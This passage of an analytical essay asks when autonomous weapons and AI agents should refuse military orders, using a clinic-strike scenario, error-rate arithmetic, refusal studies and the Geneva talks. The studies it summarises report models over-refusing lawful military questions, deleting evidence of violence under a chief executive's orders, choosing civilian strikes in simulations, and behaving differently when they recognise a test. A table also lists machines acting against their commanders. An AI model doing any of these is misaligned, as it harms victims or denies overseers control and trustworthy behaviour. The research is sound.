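Their worked example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone flying over mountains where it is likely to lose contact with its base. An onboard chip tests each manoeuvre against the plan, with or without a radio link. While the drone is out of contact, its authority to act ends at the limits set in the plan. For an armed system, the plan could limit the area, the time and the classes of target. It could also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer before certain kinds of attack.

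This check works well when a machine strays from a lawful plan, but it does less if the plan itself is criminal. Blycha and colleagues let each instrument incorporate the relevant legislation and court decisions, but they leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They reserve lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper and are still running simulations to measure how much harm the architecture prevents. For now, the architecture is a detailed design for keeping machines within their orders, with some places where a lawyer can intervene.

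### An order to strike a clinic

Suppose a commander tells an armed drone to destroy a clinic with a red cross on its roof, saying the enemy is using it as a command post. He may be right, mistaken or lying.

Under the Geneva Conventions, a clinic loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its medical role, to harm the enemy. Even then, attackers must normally give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the other side doesn't comply. Running military operations from the building would count as harmful use, but treating wounded fighters there would not. Medical staff may also carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients.

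The order passes Grimal and Pollard's first stage because the commander is who he claims to be and has the authority to order strikes. Passing this stage does not show that striking the clinic is lawful.

At the second stage, the drone's camera shows a red cross and two armed men at the door. Neither shows whether the building is a command post, since the men may be guards. Intercepted radio orders from inside would be much better evidence. The drone can check whether the target file contains such evidence and where it came from, but probably not whether it is genuine. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who remain in doubt must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes is not in military use.

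The proportionality check needs an estimate of how many patients are inside and how much the command post matters. The commander may be the drone's only source for both. The precautions check is easier because part of it is a matter of record, namely whether anyone has warned the clinic and whether the deadline has passed. If nobody has given a warning, the drone has good reason to refuse even if the building really is a command post, unless an emergency, such as soldiers under fire from the building, leaves no time for one.

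At the third stage, the drone checks the rules of engagement. If they require a higher headquarters to approve attacks on medical sites, it can look up whether headquarters has approved this one.

If a warning or an approval is missing, the best response is probably an active refusal, which lets the commander supply it and reissue the order. A preventative refusal would block any later attack on a real command post. A passive refusal would let the commander repeat the order unchanged.

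A lying commander can invent the radio intercepts, record a warning that nobody sent and understate the number of patients. The order then looks lawful at every check, and the drone attacks. The checks still make the crime harder, because the commander has to leave false records under his own name and may need others' help.

Other designs would treat the same order differently. Arkin's governor would veto the order if its constraints covered medical sites, and the veto would hold until two people signed the override. Galliott and Scholz's weapon would attack because the commander had mentioned the red cross, so its presence was expected. If he had called the building a command post and not mentioned the red cross, the weapon would abort when it detected one. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the outcome would depend on the approved plan. A rule requiring a legal officer's separate approval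 would give the clinic some protection from a commander acting alone.

### Orders that are unlawful on their face

An order is unlawful on its face if no plausible facts could make it lawful. "Kill the prisoners" is a clear example. A machine that can interpret the sentence can refuse it without a camera, a map or an estimate of military advantage. The wording of most orders to attack something, however, could describe either a lawful act or a crime.

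| Order | What the machine needs to find out | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill the prisoners" | Nothing more | Refuse and block similar orders |
| "Strike the clinic, it's a command post" | How the enemy uses it, whether there was a warning, who is inside | Refuse until the evidence is there |
| "Strike the building at these coordinates" | What the building is | Compare with no-strike lists and sensor data |
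| "Get the information by any means necessary" | What the commander means | Ask, and use only lawful means |

An order can be manifestly unlawful because of the circumstances in which it is given. "Fire" is an ordinary military order, but it is manifestly unlawful if the soldier can see that the people in front of him are kneeling captives. To recognise such an order, a machine has to check the scene as well as the text.

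A lawful order can also sound criminal. "Shoot the man in the ambulance" may be lawful if a fighter has seized the ambulance and is shooting from it.

A commander who knows that the machine refuses explicitly criminal orders can easily reword them, for example by ordering an attack on "the group in the courtyard" instead of on prisoners. Checking only an order's wording therefore works mainly against commanders who are careless or open about what they want. To recognise unlawful orders from other commanders, the machine needs information they do not control, such as its own camera images or the army's record of where it holds prisoners.

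### Orders divided among several agents

Armies divide work for good reasons, and a commander can use the same practice to hide a crime. Suppose he wants to kill forty prisoners, and several AI agents handle logistics and targeting for him. He gives each a different task:

- One agent moves the prisoners to Warehouse 6.
- Another adds Warehouse 6 to the target list as an enemy ammunition store, on the basis of a report he has written.
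- A third moves the guards away before the strike, a normal safety measure.
- A fourth sends a drone to attack the warehouse that night.

No agent receives an order that is unlawful on its face. The drone's order is authentic and describes the target as an ammunition store with no civilians nearby. The description is false and comes from the commander's report. The drone is worse placed to recognise an unlawful order than the soldiers at My Lai, who could see whom they were shooting.

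Some forms of oversight do not help much here. Blycha and colleagues address the danger that one agent in a group will exceed its authority. Each time an agent delegates work, it can pass on no more authority than it has, and the system records which agent created which. These controls would stop a logistics agent from ordering a strike. But in the warehouse case, every agent stays within its authority, because armies are allowed to move prisoners and to attack ammunition stores.

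A simple comparison of records could reveal the crime. If every prisoner's location were automatically added to the no-strike list, the drone or the targeting agent would find the warehouse on it. This requires the agents to share records, which armies often avoid for security reasons, and it fails if the commander keeps the prisoners' transfer out of the system.

Another safeguard is to check an order before anyone divides it into tasks. If the commander tells one planning agent to arrange the prisoners' deaths, that agent has the whole order and can recognise the crime and refuse. But if he divides the work himself, no machine receives the whole order. Each task could carry a record of its purpose and the evidence behind it, so that a later agent could compare the records. The commander could still lie, but he would have to keep his lies consistent across several records.

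The same problem can arise without any criminal intent. One agent may estimate the number of civilians in a building, a second choose the bomb and a third set the time of attack. If the first assumes a night attack on an empty office and the third chooses midday, each has done its job reasonably, yet the strike may be disproportionate. A person or program has to recheck the combined plan after the last change.

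### When the signs are fake

Any design that relies on protected signs gives the enemy a reason to fake them. Galliott and Scholz discuss fighters who mark their own position with something like a red cross to stop an attack. They treat this as perfidy, the betrayal of an adversary's trust in the protections of the law. IHL prohibits any improper use of the emblem, but the prohibition offers little protection against this deception if a weapon cannot tell a real emblem from a false one.

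Their answer is the rule about unexpected objects. When the weapon first detects the new emblem, it aborts the attack and logs what it detected. The targeting staff can then ask the Red Cross whether it knows of a medical site there. If the emblem is false and the building is a lawful target, the staff order the attack again with the emblem marked as expected. The deception delays the strike but doesn't permanently protect the building, though the delay may be long enough for the enemy to leave.

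An enemy could also exploit weaknesses in image-recognition software. Galliott and Scholz mention that a weapon might detect a red cross that people cannot see, or miss a real emblem because of markings that look like ordinary wear. They describe an experiment in which researchers put such markings on stop signs, and a neural network classified all of them as 45-mph speed limit signs.

The first team had cropped the altered signs out of their surroundings by hand before the network classified them. A second team tested the signs with a standard detector, which finds objects in a full scene, and the detector recognised them every time. Galliott and Scholz found this somewhat reassuring and called for further research. But other researchers fooled a standard detector with specially printed stop signs that same year, so a hospital cannot rely on the software always recognising its emblem.

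One remedy is to mark a hospital with several kinds of signal. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) suggest extending the protective emblem to other frequencies so that software can recognise it under varied conditions. A weapon that missed a painted cross in smoke or darkness might still detect another signal. An enemy can transmit a false signal or paint a false cross, so a machine would still need to check what it detects against a list of known medical sites.

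Fake information in a database may be more dangerous than a fake sign on a roof, because it can reach many machines at once. Blycha and colleagues would have the interlock reject sensor or intelligence data whose origin or integrity it cannot verify. This would catch a file altered in transit, but not a false report written by an authorised officer. They also cite a test of a system that presented every source in its registry as authoritative. It was more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in those sources than a simpler system without the registry. Adding an integrity check and one more required field in the system's responses removed the disadvantage in the affected cases.

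## How often would a machine refuse wrongly, or fail to refuse?

Any check on orders, even one as thorough as Grimal and Pollard's four-stage test, can refuse a lawful order (a false refusal) or let a criminal one through. The share of refusals that are correct depends on how good the check is and how rare criminal orders are.

### Why most refusals could be wrong

Suppose an army's machines receive 100,000 orders, of which 10 are manifestly unlawful, and their detector catches 90% of the unlawful orders and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. The machines would refuse nine of the unlawful orders and miss one. They would also refuse about 100 of the 99,990 lawful orders, so only 9 of about 109 refusals, or about 8%, would be right.

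These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many orders in any army are manifestly unlawful. The share of refusals that are right depends mostly on the false-flag rate. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.001% of lawful orders, it would make one false refusal, and about 90% of its refusals would be right. Catching all ten unlawful orders while still wrongly flagging 0.1% of lawful ones would raise the share of right refusals only from 8% to 9%.

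The same detector's refusals would be right more often in an army that gave more criminal orders. If 1,000 of the 100,000 orders were crimes, it would refuse 900 of them and about 99 lawful orders, so 90% of its refusals would be right. If criminal orders were much rarer, most of its refusals would be mistaken.

### How sure should the machine be?

A machine whose refusals are mostly wrong may still be worth having, because the two mistakes do not cost the same. Let C_r be the cost of a false refusal, C_m the cost of carrying out a crime, and p the probability that an order is unlawful. Refusing is a mistake only if the order is lawful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_r. Obeying is a mistake only if the order is unlawful, so its expected cost is p × C_m. The machine should refuse when obeying has the higher expected cost, which happens when

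p > C_r / (C_r + C_m)

If carrying out a crime is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the machine should refuse any order with more than a 1/101, or about 1%, chance of being unlawful. It should therefore refuse an order that is 98% likely to be lawful. The detector with 100 false refusals is then worth using, because it prevents nine crimes, which outweighs the false refusals if a crime is more than about 11 times as bad as a false refusal.

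The soldier's rule sets a far higher threshold than 1%. For a 95% threshold to minimise expected harm, a false refusal would have to be 19 times as bad as the crime. Hardly anyone thinks that about an order to shoot prisoners, so the soldier's high threshold must rest on reasons the formula leaves out.

The formula assumes that whoever applies it can accurately estimate p, the probability that an order is unlawful. A tired private with a narrow view of the battle can seldom rule out a 2% chance that an order is unlawful, so a 1% threshold would make him refuse constantly. The formula also leaves out the army's need for subordinates to presume that orders are lawful, and the unfairness of punishing a soldier for ignoring a 2% doubt.

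A low threshold suits a machine only if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the orders it rates as 2% likely to be unlawful are in fact unlawful. The harm from a false refusal also varies by order. Delaying a strike on an empty depot for an hour may do almost no harm. If a platoon is about to be overrun, a false refusal could kill as many people as carrying out an unlawful order would, and the threshold rises to 50%.

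A false alarm does less harm if the machine pauses to ask a question, because a lawful order is delayed rather than lost. Suppose again that a crime is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, and that an unnecessary pause is a tenth as bad as that refusal. Pausing is then worthwhile when the chance that an order is criminal exceeds about 0.1%, assuming that a pause always stops the crime. If half of the commanders who gave criminal orders confirmed them, this threshold would double to about 0.2%, still far below the threshold for refusing outright.

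*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for language models in military decision support. A separate program would check the model's output against the rules, flag uncertainty and require a human decision. But the person deciding needs time to think. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target during the war in Gaza. A person working at that speed may approve nearly everything, in which case the pause would not protect anyone.

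### Requests to break the law

Researchers have started to measure how often language models refuse wrongly or fail to refuse, but few experiments involve military requests, and none of those described here tests a weapon that receives real orders. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts that openly ask for help breaking the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. One asks which tactics are "most effective for terrorising the local population into submission". They gave each prompt to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, with no follow-up questions, and classified each answer as a refusal or not by a vote among three language models.

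Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o refused about 99%, and Mistral Large had the lowest rate, at 88.8%. But the wrongdoing in these prompts is explicit, so they resemble "kill the prisoners" much more than an order to strike a clinic that may or may not be a command post. Hernandez Delgado finds the results encouraging for law-following AI, but warns that models are not guaranteed to refuse as often in longer exchanges or when they work with a lot of autonomy.

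The models differed more in how often they explained their refusals. A commander who has made an honest mistake needs to know why the machine refused, yet o3-mini gave a reason in only 8% of cases. After Mavi and colleagues added a general instruction that cited IHL and human rights law, the figure rose to 32% for o3-mini and from 25% to 98% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Models behave very differently when a boss orders the crime. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional company and told them to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then writes to a colleague that he is stuck and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that the matter is settled "permanently" and asks it to delete everything the employee wrote that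 day.

Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each model in January 2026 and classified the answers by hand. Twelve models deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and the total across all models was 105 of 160 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did so. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

In 85 of the 105 runs in which a model obeyed, its written reasoning first acknowledged the evidence of fraud or violence. The detector in the opening example fails by missing a crime, but in these runs the models identified the evidence and still obeyed. The scenario is a single civilian story. Its instructions push the model towards obedience, but that is not unrealistic, since an army would also tell its machines to obey their commanders.

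Language models can also choose unlawful targets when nobody has ordered them to. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to attack civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. The simulations did not test refusal, but a model that would propose such a strike itself seems poorly suited to judge whether someone else's order is lawful.

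*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for battle plans in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. Claude Opus 4.6's plans respected the applicable legal constraints 92% of the time, compared with 31% for Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model had not noticed a legal constraint, the opposite of the failure Rivasseau found. Small models often authorised direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

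When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B to fit on a small device by storing its numbers at much lower precision, its compliance worsened, falling from 31% to 7.5%. A test of the full-size model in a data centre is therefore weak evidence of how the compressed version would behave on a drone.

The rankings deserve some caution because three of the tested models also scored the answers, and those three finished first, second and fourth. They used checklists written by military law experts, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

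### Refusals of lawful requests

Measured false-refusal rates range from zero to nearly 100%, depending mainly on how researchers choose the questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 general-purpose models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without AI assistance, aiming for realistic, common ones that a model might treat as unsafe. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% (DeepSeek R1) to 98.2% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite). Some models also deflected, answering vaguely or changing the subject, in up to 21.3% of cases.

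FitzGerald and colleagues work for a company that builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. Their questions also don't measure how often a model would refuse ordinary military requests, because the veterans chose questions likely to cause trouble.

Johns and colleagues found far fewer refusals. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and put them to 21 models. Six models refused between 0.4% and 1.7% of the questions, and the others refused none. The researchers had reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violent content that could set off the models' safety filters.

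GPT-5 Mini refused none of the 519 questions but 94.7% of the veterans' 221 questions. Even in the milder test, ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals. A machine that reacts to vocabulary would refuse lawful fire missions and might still accept a criminal order worded blandly.

The measured rates of current models are far from those of the detector in the opening example. In the table, the detector still catches nine of the ten criminal orders among 100,000, and only its false-flag rate changes. The last column gives the point at which the crimes the detector prevents outweigh its false refusals.

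| False-flag rate | False refusals | Share of refusals that are right | Refusing pays if a crime costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (assumed) | 1 | 90% | A ninth as much as a false refusal |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 100 | 8% | 11 times as much |
| 1.3% (DeepSeek R1, Johns and colleagues) | 1,300 | 0.7% | 144 times as much |
| 25.8% (DeepSeek R1, FitzGerald and colleagues) | 25,800 | 0.03% | 2,900 times as much |

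The last two rows are rough illustrations, because real orders differ from exam questions. They suggest that a general-purpose model would be an acceptable safeguard only for very grave crimes, or if it asked questions instead of refusing.

If an army chose a model that refuses more often, the model would probably refuse more unlawful orders but also more lawful ones. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests that would shift power from one party to another, along with control requests that would not. Models that refused one type of request more often also tended to refuse the other types more often, including the controls. This suggests that a general reluctance to help causes many refusals.

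Two of OpenAI's models show that this rule has exceptions. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the veterans' lawful questions and tried to help the injured employee in all ten runs. GPT-4.1 refused 87.3% of the questions but deleted the evidence of the crime in all ten of its runs. Its high refusal rate on military topics evidently did not stop it from carrying out a criminal order.

Li and colleagues' general claim that a model's refusals are unrelated to its legal compliance is stronger than their figures support. In their test, the three models that complied with the law most often, all closed commercial systems, also refused most often, and the three that complied least often refused least. The link disappears among the most compliant models, where GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios but complied slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 8.1%.

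Their evidence about which topics the models refuse is more convincing. All the closed models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar. The law of war is the same in both places, so those refusals probably reflect sensitivity about the topic.

### When someone claims authority

A commander who gives a criminal order may well say that a lawyer has approved it. Very few experiments test whether such claims change a model's answer, and the closest ones are civilian. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models on requests related to criminal law, with and without an opening phrase that invoked a lawyer or a supreme court. Three models refused significantly more often with the phrase, and invoking the court had a larger effect on average than invoking the lawyer.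 The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of 1,000 requests without the phrase and changed little with it. In one comparison from an earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), refusals by the model Apertus rose from 4 to 34 when the request invoked a lawyer.

*PowerBench* found that the requester's standing had a detectable effect only when all the power-shifting requests were pooled, not in any single type of request. In Rivasseau's experiment, by contrast, the model's instructions stated the chief executive's position, and several models cited his authority when they deleted the messages. A phrase in a request may therefore matter less than the role the system's owner has assigned to the requester.

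If a claim of legal approval made a model more willing to obey, a commander could get it to follow an unlawful order by falsely claiming that a lawyer had approved it. If the claim made the model more cautious, it would refuse lawful strikes more often, because most strikes that lawyers clear are lawful. The machine needs a way to verify the approval, such as a record from the legal officer's own system.

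In a related experiment, reported in *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 configurations of language models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that allowed justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still declined to help.

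Rivasseau's models obeyed even when they recognised a crime, and Pattison and Manuali's models enforced a rule they recognised as bad. Both results are worrying for a machine that must tell binding orders from criminal ones, because recognising the difference did not reliably change what the models did. Such a model might refuse to help a soldier avoid carrying out a criminal order.

### From the test to the battlefield

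Small tests cannot establish the very low error rates that an army would need. If a check makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A model that answers 519 questions without refusing could therefore still have a false-refusal rate of up to about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, testers would need about 300,000 lawful orders without a false flag, and those orders would have to resemble the ones the machine will receive in use.

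An army could collect such a sample by letting the checker judge real orders silently while lawyers reviewed its flags. This would measure false refusals fairly well but would be a very poor way to measure missed crimes. In the opening example, only ten of the 100,000 orders are criminal, and the commanders responsible would probably try to disguise them. Even if testers knew about all ten and the checker caught nine, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and nearly 100%. To get a better estimate, the army would have to invent criminal orders, which brings back the problem of realism.

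Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, which Rivasseau mentions as a possible weakness of his experiment. A model that recognises a test could refuse a criminal request that it would carry out in real use, a danger Hernandez Delgado calls performative compliance. Or it may delete the bleeding employee's messages, which it would keep in real use, because it believes he is fictional. Nobody can correct a test result for this bias without knowing which effect is stronger.

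Armies would face another version of this problem because they rehearse constantly. A model that learned from exercises that prisoners and villages are often imaginary might treat a real order as a rehearsal. Testers can make simulations harder to recognise by using the same software, message formats and delays as real operations, but they must then make very sure no simulated order reaches a loaded weapon.

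Shoker and Dorsey argue that companies test models in controlled, static settings, so the results are weak evidence of how the models behave under time pressure and in a hierarchy. They want states to test the whole system, including the data, the interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. They report that the United States credits AI-enabled systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran. At 1,000 orders a day, a checker that wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful orders would stop about one lawful strike a day. That is manageable if someone has time to review the flag, but a laboratory test of the model alone would not show whether anyone does.

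Johns and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions do not cover deception, uncertain sensor data, disrupted communications or complicated command relationships. They therefore treat a high score as evidence of competence on structured questions, not of readiness for autonomous use. Even on those questions, the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees, where many manifestly unlawful orders arise.

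### When people get it wrong

A machine's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with, and people misjudge targets too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. His platoon had been in a firefight for twenty hours when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

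Ramos had air support, working radios and experienced soldiers, and every report agreed. His order was not manifestly unlawful, so a machine built to refuse obvious crimes would have had no reason to stop it. A machine that received the same reports would probably have made the same mistake. To do better, it would have needed information independent of those reports, such as the positions of friendly troops.

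Ramos thinks that AI systems which combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine decide whom to kill in close combat. He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers judge such scenes by context and intent as well as by what they see. His own mistake weakens his case for human judgment, but it supports his narrower proposal that machines should inform the decision. Under the cost rule, a warning to Ramos would have risked much less than a refusal, which could have left his platoon without covering fire if the reports had been right.

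No one can estimate from one account how often soldiers make such mistakes. Investigations usually start after a strike has gone wrong and don't count the orders that soldiers judged correctly, so they don't provide an error rate to compare with a model's.

Human and model refusal rates for criminal orders are also hard to compare. In the 2025 survey of American troops, between a third and a half said they would refuse particular unlawful orders, while the models Mavi and colleagues tested refused 88.8% to 100% of prompts. But the troops were predicting their own conduct under orders, and the models were answering a stranger's question. When Rivasseau gave models a superior to obey, they refused in 55 of 160 runs (about 34%), close to the bottom of the troops' range.

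A fair comparison would give soldiers and models the same orders, information and time to decide, and would include enough lawful orders to measure how often each wrongly refuses. It would also have to measure how often errors occur together, since copies of one model are more likely than soldiers to make the same mistakes.

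## Can commanders keep control of a machine that can refuse?

Armies can plan around weapons that sometimes fail, because they know roughly how often a shell is a dud or an engine won't start. Refusals are harder to plan for because they depend on how the machine interprets an order and what its sensors show at that moment. The commander may not learn that the machine will refuse until he needs it to act. A careful officer could reasonably prefer a machine that always obeys and leave legal judgment to people.

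### The commander's objection

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river. Infantry will go over in boats while forty drones attack the enemy guns on the far bank. As the boats enter the water, the drones detect farm workers near the guns and refuse to fire. The soldiers lose their cover and cannot turn back in time.

Human crews might hesitate too, but probably not all of them. Copies of one model are likely to refuse together, so a commander can't make up for refusals by sending more of them, as is standard with unreliable weapons. If a missile fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, firing two raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%. If drones refuse one time in ten but always together, sending two leaves the chance at 90%. The commander has to keep a different kind of backup ready, such as artillery.

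Refusals may also come when they do the most damage. A machine has more trouble confirming that an attack is lawful when civilians are close to the fighting, smoke blocks its cameras or it has lost radio contact. Troops often need its help most in those same conditions.

An enemy who learns what makes the machine hold fire can create those conditions, for example by keeping villagers near his guns or jamming the radio link that the machine would use to ask for confirmation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A similar trick could make a machine detect civilians who aren't there. Fighters already exploit the restraint of human soldiers by hiding among civilians, but a trick that fools one copy of a model can fool all of them until engineers fix the model.

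The last part of the objection is about authority. When a soldier refuses an order, a court can decide whether he was right and punish him if he was not, but nobody can court-martial a machine. The law also leaves some judgments to the commander. Devitt notes that international courts assess proportionality by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. A machine that stops a strike because it weighs civilian harm differently replaces the commander's judgment with its own, perhaps without anyone having given it that power.

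These complaints apply much less to a machine that refuses only obvious crimes. A law-abiding commander does not have to plan for its refusal to shoot prisoners, because he will never order that, though he does have to plan for its mistakes. The complaint about authority also fails if the state built the machine to refuse such orders. A private on guard duty may stop a colonel who has no pass, because the colonel's superiors gave the private that authority. The complaint is sound against a machine that refuses on grounds nobody approved.

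### When holding fire is dangerous

Humanitarian organisations also want machines to be predictable, but for a different reason. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC has warned that this makes it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path.

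The ICRC is concerned about force that nobody can foresee or limit. A machine that unexpectedly declines to attack uses no force, so it does not add to that danger. It can still cause deaths if people depend on it for protection, such as when a system guarding a field hospital against incoming drones delays firing while it checks whether it is allowed to.

This suggests treating attack and defence differently. Intercepting missiles over open sea rarely raises a legal question, and the commander has only seconds to act. He would have good reason to want simple, fixed rules there, and more checks when he has hours to plan a strike on a building.

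### What states have promised about command

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. One is that states must ensure accountability for these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because states cannot transfer accountability to machines.

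The chain-of-command principle concerns who answers for what a weapon does. A lawyer could read it as an objection to machines that refuse, since a commander who can't make a weapon fire has lost some control over it. But soldiers belong to the chain of command and still have to refuse to shoot prisoners. A machine's refusal is compatible with the principle if a person in the chain learns of it and can decide what to do next. It is much less compatible if the machine doesn't report its refusal and headquarters believes the strike took place.

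The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, contains a similar commitment to a responsible human chain of command. It is not binding, but the dozens of states that have endorsed it also pledge to build in safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A machine that refuses an order can meet that standard if people can still switch it off.

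Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version, whose definition Devitt uses, counts a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even when an operator can override it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

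The same version requires a weapon to break off an attack or get more input from its operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. American policy therefore already includes a narrow kind of refusal, in which the weapon stops in order to stay within the commander's intentions. A machine that refused an order to shoot prisoners would be acting against the commander's intentions, and the 2023 version has no rule for that case.

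None of these commitments requires a commander to control every action. Devitt suggests replacing the disputed phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", because a commander can be responsible for how he deploys a system without directing it constantly. He already gives orders to people, lets them interpret those orders, and answers for the result.

### The talks in Geneva

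States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. In early September 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment to comply with international law, and restricts systems that cannot comply with it. Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability and reliability.

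Two of those deletions affect refusal. Because the text now mentions only use, it would be harder to add a rule that armies should field only machines that refuse criminal orders, which is a rule about design. The deleted predictability requirement would have covered a machine's refusals as well as its attacks, so commanders who worry about unpredictable refusals could have cited it.

The agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together", may also matter. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares this wording with earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. Those drafts would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Sari thinks the looser wording could bring in assets simply because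 they may feed into targeting, and that states might then have to put them through a weapons review. On this reading, a program that checks orders for legality could count as part of the weapon even though the weapon can fire without it, and lawyers would then have to review how it refuses.

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group may develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations rejected "negotiate".

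Support for a treaty is broad but not sufficient. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Washington and Moscow prefer national guidelines, and in September the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

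These disputes are mostly about machines that attack without a person's approval. For now, each state can decide for itself how to handle a machine that refuses to carry out an attack a person has approved.

### Degrees of refusal

How much control a commander loses depends on what the machine does after it decides not to obey immediately.

| What the machine does | What the commander can still do |
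|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation | Confirm the order, and the machine carries it out |
| Declines and reports the order | Supply evidence, use another weapon or appeal to a superior |
| Declines and blocks similar orders | Ask someone with the authority to lift the block |
| Acts against him, for example by locking his account or disabling his other weapons | Very little, unless he can shut the machine down |

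Grimal and Pollard's passive, active and preventative refusals correspond roughly to asking, declining and blocking. None of the three corresponds to acting against the person who gave the order.

Having the machine ask for confirmation takes the least control from commanders but also gives the least protection, since a hurried commander may approve everything. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

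Reporting protects people only if the report reaches someone other than the commander. A company commander who orders a massacre can switch to another weapon if his drone refuses and notifies only him, but he has to expect questions if it also notifies brigade headquarters. The extra report does little harm to a commander with an honest reason for his order, unless headquarters treats every report as an accusation. In that case, officers will learn to avoid the machine or to phrase their orders in ways that don't trigger a report.

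Blocking suits an order to kill prisoners, but it works badly when the machine has made a mistake that new information would correct. If a drone blocks attacks on a building it has wrongly identified as a school, and the radio link then fails, nobody can lift the block when enemy fighters start shooting from the roof.

### Intelligent disobedience

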